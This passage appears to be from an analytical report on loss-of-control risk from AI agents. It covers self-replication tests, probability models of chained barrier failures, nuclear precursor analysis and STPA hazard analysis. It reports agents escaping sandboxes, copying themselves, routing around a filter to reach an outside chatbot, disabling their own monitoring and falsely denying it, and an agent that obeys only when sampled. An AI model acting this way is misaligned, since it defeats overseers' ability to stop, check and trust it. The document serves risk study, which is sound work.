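If an agent's model could set up a working copy of itself elsewhere and keep it running, ending the agent's runs would no longer stop it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for this ability as "speculative", because only two of the studies tested it and their results conflicted.

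Newer models have done better. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers told agents to take over another machine in a laboratory and start a working copy of a model there, with no human help. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, identifies the testers as Palisade Research. It says that Alibaba's model Qwen completed the whole cycle and that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4. The agents were following instructions, so the results are evidence that they can do this, but not that they tend to do it unprompted.

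In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic asked whether models could spread on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, and others at least as strong completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Copies might take days to double in number, but there would be no central place to switch them off.

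Making a copy is easier than keeping it running. Renting a server usually requires a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity. In RepliBench, AISI's set of tests for these abilities, models completed some individual tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods. Using household devices would avoid the rental problem but would be slower.

Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models, Albeu reports. An AI company's own systems are such an environment, and OpenAI's agents took control of a cluster in one on 19 July. They are not known to have started any copies there, but after that date a responder could not assume that ending the original runs would be enough to stop them.

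### Different models under different conditions

The abilities in this evidence belong to different systems, and nobody has built one that combines them all. Mythos 5 created false identities, an internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, and Qwen copied itself in a laboratory. When OpenAI announced that it was preparing for critical cyber capabilities, it said Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face".

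This objection was stronger a year ago. GPT-6 Astra is a single general-purpose model, and OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and that it also leads in computer and browser use. It broke into a hardened network in every completed run. In September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

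The reply is weaker against the objection that conditions differed. AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards off and asked the model to break in, whereas customers get a model with its safeguards on. The copying experiments used other models. A model that has each ability may also fail to use them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman's small models completed many steps separately but struggled with the whole task. Uuk and colleagues assessed eight dangerous properties one by one and acknowledge that they did not model how the properties would interact.

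### The complete chain

No experiment has tested the whole argument. Such a test would give one agent an ordinary task and measure whether it loses track of a limit or gets stuck, oversteps, moves through a defended network, and keeps itself running somewhere else, all while competent people try to stop it.

Each existing test leaves out something that would probably matter. *The Missing Boundary* used a simulation with no defences beyond the instructions themselves. AISI has acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automatic protection, but nobody acted on the warnings.

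Some of the gap may be permanent. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. It would be irresponsible, for example, to release a self-copying model onto the internet to find out whether people can remove it.

A test against a live security team inside an isolated network would be much less dangerous and would show whether defenders notice a 15-hour intrusion before it succeeds. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and start some agents outside the network and others inside. Those changes would correct the setup error but would not add defenders.

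## Probability models of a chain of failures

Without an experiment on the complete chain, an estimate of its probability has to come from evidence about its parts. Agents whose limits had gone missing overstepped in 62% of Ying and colleagues' later runs, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 copied itself to another machine in 81% of attempts. These rates can't be multiplied into a meaningful probability (the product is about 50%), because they come from different systems, some of which were following instructions to attack or copy, and none of the tests had people trying to stop the agent.

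### Multiplying along a chain

Suppose an agent has to get past four barriers: a sandbox, a permission check, a monitor and a security team. On 10,000 occasions an agent tests the sandbox, and on 1,000 of them the sandbox fails. Only those 1,000 matter for the next step. If the permission check fails on 300 of them, both barriers fail on 300 occasions in 10,000, which is 10% times 30%. The 30% is a conditional probability: the chance that the permission check fails given that the sandbox already has. Continuing in the same way gives the probability of the whole chain, where F₁ to F₄ are the four failures and the vertical bar means "given":

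$$P(F_1, F_2, F_3, F_4) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2) \times P(F_4 \mid F_1, F_2, F_3)$$

This formula always holds. People often replace the conditional probabilities with the rate at which each barrier fails when tested separately. That is valid only if the barriers are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change how likely the others are to fail.

If each of four barriers fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

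Now suppose that all four rely on the same thing, such as a shared login, and that it is faulty 5% of the time. During a fault, each barrier fails 60% of the time. Otherwise each fails 7.37% of the time. Anyone who tested the barriers separately would notice no difference, because each still fails 10% of the time overall:

$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.0737 \approx 0.10$$

The probability that all four fail together is very different:

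$$0.05 \times 0.60^4 + 0.95 \times 0.0737^4 \approx 0.0065$$

That is 0.65%, or about 1 in 150, which is about 65 times the probability for independent barriers.

| Step | Independent barriers | Barriers with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox fails | 10% | 10% |
| The permission check fails, given that | 10% | 23% |
| The monitor fails, given both | 10% | 48% |
| The security team fails, given all three | 10% | 58% |
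| All four fail | 0.01% | 0.65% |

Each failure is evidence that the shared login is faulty. The chance of a fault is 5% at the start, 30% once the sandbox has failed, 78% after two failures and 97% after three. By then the security team is working under nearly the worst conditions it ever faces, so its overall failure rate of one in ten understates the chance that it will fail.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It can happen even when the barriers are only weakly connected. In the example, the correlation between any two of them is only about 0.15, where 1 means they always fail together. A tester could detect it by recording how often two barriers fail together, which is 2.3% of the time instead of the 1% expected if they failed independently.

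The example also shows why adding barriers can be a poor remedy. A fifth barrier with the same weakness lowers the probability that every barrier fails from 0.65% to 0.39%. Removing the shared weakness from the original four barriers, with each failing 7.37% of the time, lowers it to about 0.003%, or 1 in 34,000.

The 5% and the 60% are invented, and measuring the real values would be hard. OpenAI's package store was a shared weakness of this kind, but a single case can't show how often such weaknesses are present. If we know only that each of four barriers fails 10% of the time, the probability of all four failing could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

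One failure can also make the next less likely. If a broken sandbox sets off an alarm, the security team will be more alert, so multiplying the separate failure rates will overstate the danger. This happened between companies in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to halt its own cyber evaluations.

### Repeated attempts by one agent

The four-barrier example gives the agent a single try, but OpenAI's long-horizon model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. Bouke built his competing-hazards model for agents that keep trying. It treats a run as a series of attempts, up to a fixed budget. An attempt ends the run if the agent completes its task within its limits, stops safely, or escapes. "Escape" means any action that takes effect outside the agent's limits, so it covers much more than leaving a sandbox. If a barrier blocks an out-of-scope action, the run continues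 and the agent can try again.

A run ends with completion, a safe stop or escape, and whichever comes first rules out the others. At each attempt, let *s* be the chance of completion, *g* the chance of a safe stop and *e* the chance of escape. As before, *e* is the chance that the agent tries an out-of-scope action times the chance that the environment lets it take effect. Let *h* be the total chance that the run ends at that attempt, here *s* + *g* + *e*.

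To escape at the fifth attempt, an agent must first get through four attempts without the run ending. Adding up the chances for every attempt from the first to the last, *K*, gives the probability of an escape at some point in the run, where the small numbers show which attempt each chance belongs to:

$$F_E(K) = e_1 + (1-h_1)\,e_2 + (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\,e_3 + \cdots + (1-h_1)\cdots(1-h_{K-1})\,e_K$$

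If the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, this simplifies to:

$$F_E(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the probability that the run has ended by attempt *K*, and *e/h* is the share of endings that are escapes. For ten attempts, with completion and escape each having a 0.01 chance per attempt, the formula gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or 0.0915. (Bouke prints 0.092, which is slightly too high.)

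The table applies Bouke's formula to other cases. He gives the ten-attempt figure for the last row, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Chances at each attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion 1%, escape 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| The same, plus safe stop 2% | 8.4% | 25% | 25% |
| Impossible task: escape 1% only | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Impossible task: escape 1%, safe stop 2% | 8.8% | 32% | 33% |
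| Completion 10%, escape 10% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

With ten attempts, the first four rows are almost the same, but with 100 they range from 25% to 63%. An evaluator who ran only short tests would have trouble telling an agent that makes safe stops from one that never does, or a possible task from an impossible one. Zhong and colleagues' experiment allowed at most ten submissions, so it corresponds to the first column.

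If a task is impossible, an escape is certain in the long run only if nothing else can end the run. A 2% chance of a safe stop lowers the long-run chance of escape from 100% to 33%. A monitor that ends runs has a similar effect because it adds another way for a run to end before an escape, but one that only watches doesn't change the calculation until somebody acts on what it detects.

Bouke also uses the formula to find the largest budget that keeps the probability of an escape below a chosen limit. If each attempt has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of an escape, a company willing to accept a 5% chance of an escape overall could allow five attempts. He warns against applying such a limit to a different budget without further evidence, since an agent that knows how many attempts remain may behave differently. The chances may also rise during a run, and an agent that learns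 from its blocked attempts would escape more often than the simple formula predicts.

### Ten agents, or twenty thousand

If ten agents each have a 0.0915 chance of escaping and are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is one minus the chance that none does:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0915)^{10} \approx 0.62$$

If the agents' escapes are not independent, the chance that at least one of the ten escapes could be anywhere between 0.0915 and 0.915. It is lowest if the agents always escape on the same occasions, because the chance for ten is then the same as for one. It is highest if no two ever escape on the same occasion, because their chances then add up. Bouke points out that keeping agents from communicating does not make them independent, since they may still share a model, an environment or a difficult task.

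A common cause therefore makes it less likely that at least one agent escapes, but far more likely that many escape together. The probability that all ten escape together is about four in 100 billion if they are independent, and 9.1% if they always escape on the same occasions.

Whether the timing of incidents or the chance of at least one matters more depends on how incidents combine. When responders are the bottleneck, as in the example of the bank, the port and the water company, ten escapes at once are much worse than ten spread over a year. In the Hugging Face attack, a single request for help started the main message board, so the chance of at least one such request mattered more. That chance rises quickly with the number of agents. If each of 20,000 independent agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of posting such a request, the chance that at least one would do so is 86%.

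None of these figures account for agents sharing information. An agent that reads how another got past a barrier has a higher chance of escape at every later attempt. Even without sharing, ten agents with ten attempts each have a higher chance of an escape (62%) than one agent with 100 attempts (43%), because a single agent stops for good when it completes its task, whereas if one of ten does, the other nine carry on. Bouke proposes an experiment that would directly measure how much one incident can contribute to another. It would give groups of agents the same total number of attempts, with and without a shared channel.

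### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to multiply probabilities along a chain of AI failures is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The paper estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically and permanently reduces how well humanity's future could go. That outcome is far more extreme than most combined failures. Carlsmith split it into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

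| Premise, abridged | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and that understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
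| The power-seeking grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. He published that figure in 2021 and raised his estimate to more than 10% in a May 2022 note. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so the 5% is better read as a summary of his opinions than as a measurement. He also considers it a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premise were false. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

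Two of the premises are directly relevant to contained incidents. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting that damage would reach $1 trillion is that he expects many smaller failures to come first, which would give people a chance to respond. He also thinks it quite possible that people would contain a series of increasingly severe failures through product recalls, new laws and international agreements. In the chain formula, each contained incident would lower the probability of the next step.

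But Carlsmith warns against relying on this. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and some repairs change only the behaviour that people observed. If developers penalise a model for lying, for instance, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. They would then see fewer incidents, but the danger would not have fallen. Some companies may also carry on despite the warnings, which puts pressure on more cautious competitors to do the same.

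### Can a long chain make the answer too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls one danger of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so each extra premise tends to lower the product whether or not it adds a real obstacle. Someone who gives every premise 50% will get 12.5% from three premises and 1.6% from six. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give a later premise the probability it has today. But a fifth premise would be much more likely if the first four were true. This is the same mistake as using the security team's ordinary 10% after three other barriers have failed.

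Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith had included a shorter version of his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

Both men used the same three premises, so the length of the chain can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%. They mainly disagree about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and whether people could stop the ones that do. Carlsmith got 5% from both versions, but this is weak evidence that he avoided the fallacy because, as he acknowledges, he tried to keep his numbers consistent, and by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

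Soares's remedy is to write out the good outcome as a chain too. Survival may also need several things to go right, and if all of them are necessary, survival looks improbable instead. Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly need all of them. For example, a research community of modest ability might still succeed if the technical problem turned out to be easy.

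The way the combination argument is described can similarly change how likely a disaster seems. It seems unlikely if every failure in a chain must happen, but likely if people must contain every incident in a long series to prevent it. For example, if 100 independent incidents happen in a year and people have a 99% chance of containing each one, the chance that they contain all 100 is only about 37%. Both descriptions are valid because they answer different questions, but the 99% figure needs just as much evidence as the failure rates in the chain.

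People also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. A story in which an AI agent leaks passwords, a gang finds them and the gang breaks into a hospital can feel more plausible than the bare claim that a gang breaks into a hospital. But the story can't be more probable, because the claim is true whenever the story is. This makes vivid AI scenarios easy to overrate, including scenarios about how incidents might combine.

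The blog Farnam Street quotes a 1974 passage in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the probability of a single stage and don't adjust it far enough. Someone who guesses the probability of a whole sequence at once will probably make this error. Multiplying many cautious estimates will probably give an answer that is too low, which is the multiple-stage fallacy. Making both estimates is a useful check, because a large gap between them means that at least one needs revising.

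### Many routes to the same failure

A disaster that can happen through several chains of failures is more likely than any one of those chains. Suppose there are ten chains, each with its own four barriers and, as in the earlier example, a 0.65% chance that all four fail. If the chains are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 6.3%. If a single shared weakness affects all ten, the chance falls to 3.8%, because the chains then tend to occur together. A shared weakness therefore makes each chain more likely but limits how much additional chains add to the overall risk.

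Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking a necessary step makes one pathway safer, but that an analyst has to examine the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share before drawing a conclusion about the overall risk. They also argue that evidence for one step does not support a whole pathway.

Listing routes can also introduce error. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of the problem with long chains. People are as reluctant to give a scenario a probability of 1 in 100,000 as they are to give a premise 99%. If an author lists 100 independent scenarios and gives each a probability of 1%, the probability that at least one occurs comes to 63%, even if most of the scenarios are negligibly likely.

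Some safety engineers object to modeling accidents as chains of failures at all. They argue that an accident can come from interactions in which no single part fails. Those who do use chains can best limit the guesswork by starting from an event that has already happened.

### How regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, has for decades calculated how close certain events came to damaging a reactor's core. In 1978 a review group recommended that it analyse events that could have started an accident. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program to do this after the reactor core at Three Mile Island was damaged in 1979.

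The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts start with a risk model of the plant where the event happened, which contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed in the model, then calculate the probability that the remaining protections would have failed too. They also consider whether the operators could have repaired or bypassed the broken equipment in time.

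If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance. If equipment was broken but was not needed while it was out of service, they calculate how much its absence raised the probability of core damage over that period. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000, although some disturbances have a higher threshold.

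At the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996, electrical faults cut off outside power, and one of the emergency generators could not supply its circuit for nearly two and a half hours. The core was not damaged, but the NRC estimated the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

The four-barrier example shows how much such a result depends on common causes. Suppose the sandbox and the permission check have failed but the monitor and the security team have held. An analyst who treats the barriers as independent will put the chance of the complete accident at 10% times 10%, or 1%. If the barriers share the weakness described earlier, the chance is 28%. The same contained incident could therefore be fairly reassuring or a very narrow escape, and a reader couldn't tell which from the event report alone.

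NRC analysts also look for failures that overlap in time, even if they have unrelated causes. In one of the agency's examples, a cooling pump is out of action for three months without anyone knowing, and a different pump is out for three months, with an overlap of six weeks. The analysts calculate the risk of both failures together for those six weeks. For the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, they combined cracks in the reactor vessel's fittings, a drain that might have clogged and pumps that might have failed, although people had discovered these problems on different dates. The combined analysis gave a probability of 6 in 1,000.

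The combination argument requires something close to this of AI incidents. The weakness in the Australian Medicare portal stayed open from June to September 2026, a period that includes the Hugging Face attack and AISI's test. An analyst would ask whether an agent or a criminal in one incident could have used the weakness in another. The answer may well be no, but because of the late disclosures, no one could ask at the time.

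The nuclear programme has many events to analyse. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and 262 of them (0.42%) passed the threshold. In 2024, plants filed 165 reports. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for that year, one of which did not come from such a report.

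Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If AI incidents are similar, we can learn little from a long list of them, and the few events in which several barriers failed at once deserve most of the attention. The number of incidents could fall while the total risk rose.

The method still has gaps after more than forty years. Most of the NRC's plant models leave out internal fires or floods, so analysts have to judge those separately. Plants usually don't have to report the failure of one part of a system that has backups, which can hide overlapping failures. Analysts can also calculate probabilities only for sequences that somebody has put in the model.

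### What an estimate for AI would require

An AI precursor estimate would give, for example, the probability that OpenAI's agents would become impossible for anyone to stop, given everything that had failed by 13 July 2026. It would first need an agreed endpoint. Core damage is a physical condition that engineers can define in advance, but the official definitions of loss of control disagree even about whether the loss has to last.

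The analyst would then need to map the remaining barriers and the ways past them, with a failure rate for each under the conditions of the event. For the Hugging Face attack, the analyst would need to know how often a company in Hugging Face's position notices such an intrusion within a day, and how often agents that control a cluster start copies of a model there. Separate tests of a well-behaved agent in an intact environment can't supply these figures.

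Existing records seldom contain even the simpler quantities. Of the 102 evaluations Bouke reviewed, only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 26 released at least some records of individual steps. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, and 90 did not record whether the agent had information about its budget. A 1% chance per minute and a 1% chance per tool call are different risks, so multiplying them would repeat the mistake of the 50% figure.

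Bouke's proposed record has one row for each attempt and includes a label for runs that share a task or belong to the same group of agents. Without that label, an analyst can't tell whether ten failures are independent or repeats of the same failure.

Even good records of AI failures would soon be out of date. A reactor design stays in use for decades, so failures from the 1990s can still inform an estimate today, but AI models change much faster. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat a simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra beat in every run later the same year. An estimated failure rate for that network's security would have risen from zero to 100%, even though the network had not changed.

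Several recent works come close to a precursor estimate but don't make one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps step-by-step pathways for six kinds of risk, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but chose not to assign probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki also decline to give a number. Carlsmith gives one, but it is a forecast that doesn't start from an actual event. Bouke mentions work by Korbak and others that uses contests between attackers and defenders to put a limit on the estimated chance of an agent escaping while in use. He has also written a program that calculates the quantities in his own model. So far he has only checked that the program works, using a small model, and he draws no conclusions from that test about how agents behave.

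AI companies have begun work on the conditional probabilities, though they don't describe it that way. Anthropic retested its monitors and filters, and OpenAI estimated how early its current monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack. Both were asking whether a barrier would have held after others had failed. Precursor analysts ask the same question, but the two companies asked it only about a few known events. A precursor estimate would also need the chance that staff fail to act on an alert, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

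## Hazard analysis of systems whose failures interact

OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the agents' use of the package store on 27 June 2026, but they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later view that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Including that decision as one more failure rate in a chain of probabilities can't explain why people who had the main facts decided as they did. Hazard analysts try to explain such decisions by studying how people, information and machinery affect each other.

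### Three pictures of an accident

In the 1990s the psychologist James Reason popularised the comparison of defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Some holes come from mistakes by the people operating the system, and others from earlier decisions by designers and managers, which Reason called latent conditions because they can go unnoticed for years. OpenAI's decision to run its July tests without monitors was a latent condition in this sense.

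The main objection to Reason's Swiss cheese diagram is that it doesn't specify what the holes are or why they line up, so it fits almost any accident afterwards but predicts few. It also makes the defences, drawn as slices, look separate, yet flaws in OpenAI's package store put holes in two of them at once. Reason's theory allows for this, since one management decision can weaken several defences, but the diagram doesn't help an analyst find such a decision.

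The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to step in. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can add complexity and so create new ways to fail.

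OpenAI's test environment was complex in July. Agents used a tool for fetching software to pass messages, reach the internet and hide a stolen key. But the environment was fairly loosely coupled. The agents stopped when someone ended their runs, whereas a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down. OpenAI could also pause its tests without interrupting an essential service. A hospital or power company that depended on agents would have much less slack. By Perrow's criteria, moving an agent from a test into an essential service raises the danger even if the agent behaves the same way.

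Perrow's critics object that nobody has a good way to measure interactive complexity or tight coupling, which makes his theory hard to test. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to have both properties yet have had few serious accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan answered in 1993 with a history of near misses involving American nuclear weapons, which also had a reassuring safety record. A run of contained AI incidents can likewise reflect sound defences, luck or both.

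Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when the people and machines that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, whether or not any part has broken. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a procedure based on this idea. The main objection to STPA is that its results depend on the analyst. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, concede that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same documents. They see this as normal for such methods, which leave a record of each judgement for others to check.

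### How STPA works

An STPA analysis has four steps.

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A safety team, for example, can end an agent's run, and it learns about the run from logs and alerts. The team acts on its own picture of what the agent is doing, which may be wrong or out of date.
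3. They ask when each command could be dangerous. Someone may fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or not long enough.
4. They look for scenarios that would explain each dangerous case.

John Thomas, who wrote the method's handbook with Leveson, sorts the scenarios into four kinds. The examples come from incidents in earlier sections.

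| Kind of scenario | What goes wrong | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | The controller has correct feedback but gives the wrong command, or none | OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June |
| Bad feedback | Information is missing, late or false, so the controller decides wrongly | Services Australia left its portal open for twelve weeks because it didn't know about the breach |
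| Failed command | The controller decides correctly, but something prevents the command from being executed | An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, and the command did not work |
| Command without effect | The command goes through, but the system does not respond as expected | OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, and agents soon made another |

In the Opus 4.6 example, the controller is the agent. STPA allows this because an agent takes commands from people and gives commands to other software. The table also shows why different kinds of failure need different repairs. A more sensitive monitor might have helped Services Australia, but OpenAI's staff had already received an alert.

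### A bomb-threat monitor and a coding agent

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. Human controllers check samples of the agent's work and can update the agent or the list of terms it should flag.

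Some of the scenarios are easy to foresee. For example, the controllers may decide to add new code words, but approval and testing take so long that plotters use those words undetected. In a less obvious scenario, no part is broken. The agent learns signs of a bomb plot that are more reliable than the listed terms and starts using them instead. The controllers' samples correctly show that it is ignoring some of the terms, but the controllers don't understand why, so they order it back to the list. If they succeed, the agency may miss more plots.

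In another scenario, the samples are misleading in the opposite direction because the agent can predict which chats the controllers will check and follows its instructions only in those. The controllers could not tell a better agent from a deceptive one using the samples alone.

Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply, but they did not compare it with frameworks built on other methods, and they do not claim that it finds every hazard. They studied a single control loop and excluded interactions among several agents or between separate systems. The July message board and the key that one group of agents left for another both fall outside that scope, so the paper is only indirect evidence about combined failures.

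Their discussion of gradual decay is more directly relevant. Drawing on Leveson, they describe how an organisation that has had no accidents grows complacent and its controls weaken in several places, until one event combines with several of these weaknesses to cause an accident. Investigators who repair only what triggered the accident leave the causes of the decay in place. Contained incidents can interrupt this process only if somebody notices them.

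Carlucci and colleagues studied a more realistic case, a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from developers' published documents. They define loss of control partly by time: people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt an agent's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. Three of their eight hazards concern monitoring and shutdown:

- Agents act faster than people can detect and stop them.
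- The system under evaluation influences the tools that evaluate it.
- Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

The STPA analysis produced about 250 scenarios, grouped into 35 broad types. One instance of a language model drafted the scenarios and another grouped them. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a model may have skewed the list, and a model might also share blind spots with the agents under study.

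They used a related method to look for gaps in the companies' published rules. The documents refer to an authority to pause or restrict a model but do not name who holds it. They name someone who can approve a model's temporary use before a full audit, but no one who can cut that use back. The companies may have assigned people to these roles without saying so, but an outsider can't check.

A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to find ways a system can become unsafe while everyone does acceptable work. Over several months, a company might grant exceptions to its permissions, retire monitoring rules that never caught anything, and give the same reviewers more code to check. Each change is reasonable, but all three weaken control. They have a common cause in the pressure for productivity, even though there is no fault for an engineer to find.

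The problem arises suddenly when a company installs a new model but keeps monitors tuned to the old one. Something similar happened with OpenAI's long-horizon model, which escaped a sandbox that had contained earlier models.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that these patterns occur inside any company, because they had no access to operating records. This third method also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent that deliberately adapted to avoid a monitor.

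### The September shutdown failure

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues and fragments of text. It was supposed to work without internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent began probing its restrictions when its searches led nowhere. A filter blocked its direct attempt to reach a public chatbot. The agent then found an indirect route, tested it with a simple question about France and sent 18 more requests for help with the task.

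Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.

The automatic shutdown was a failed command. The filter was a command without effect, since it blocked one request and the agent went around it. The delay by staff is harder to classify:

- If they assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, they had bad feedback, and a clear display of which runs were still active would help.
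- If they knew it had failed and took two hours to decide what to do, they made a wrong decision, and OpenAI would need a firmer rule about who can end a run.
- If they tried to end the run earlier and couldn't, they had a second failed command, and the remedy would be another way to cut the agent off.

The press accounts do not explain which of these happened.

Bad feedback affected other runs too. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's later review found more agents that had reached outside services by a similar route, and that the monitor had underrated the severity of some of these cases. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI had also sometimes concluded that it had not got out, even though its requests had left the sandbox.

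Before the incident, OpenAI relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe. By OpenAI's account, the argument depended on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false, and the second held in this run but was doubtful in others. Neither covers what happens after detection. The alert came 15 minutes into the roughly 165 minutes between the breach and the stop, so even instant detection would have shortened the episode by less than a tenth.

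The attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July shows why response time matters. Agents read stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert. A response as slow as September's would have stopped them about ten minutes before they read the secrets. Meeting OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts would have stopped them more than two hours before.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. According to Mediafax, it also added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to close the escape route, and revised its procedures for intervening. The blocks address this route, while the revised procedures could also help with an escape that nobody has foreseen.

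### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested this could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

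The classification depends on whom an analyst treats as the controller. If the controller is the safety team, these are cases of bad feedback, because the agents degraded the information the team would use for its next decision, and the false denial degraded it further. If the controller is the agent, the instruction was sound and the agent made a wrong decision about what the instruction allowed. These cases are also examples of a hazard described by Carlucci and colleagues, in which a system influences the tools used to evaluate it.

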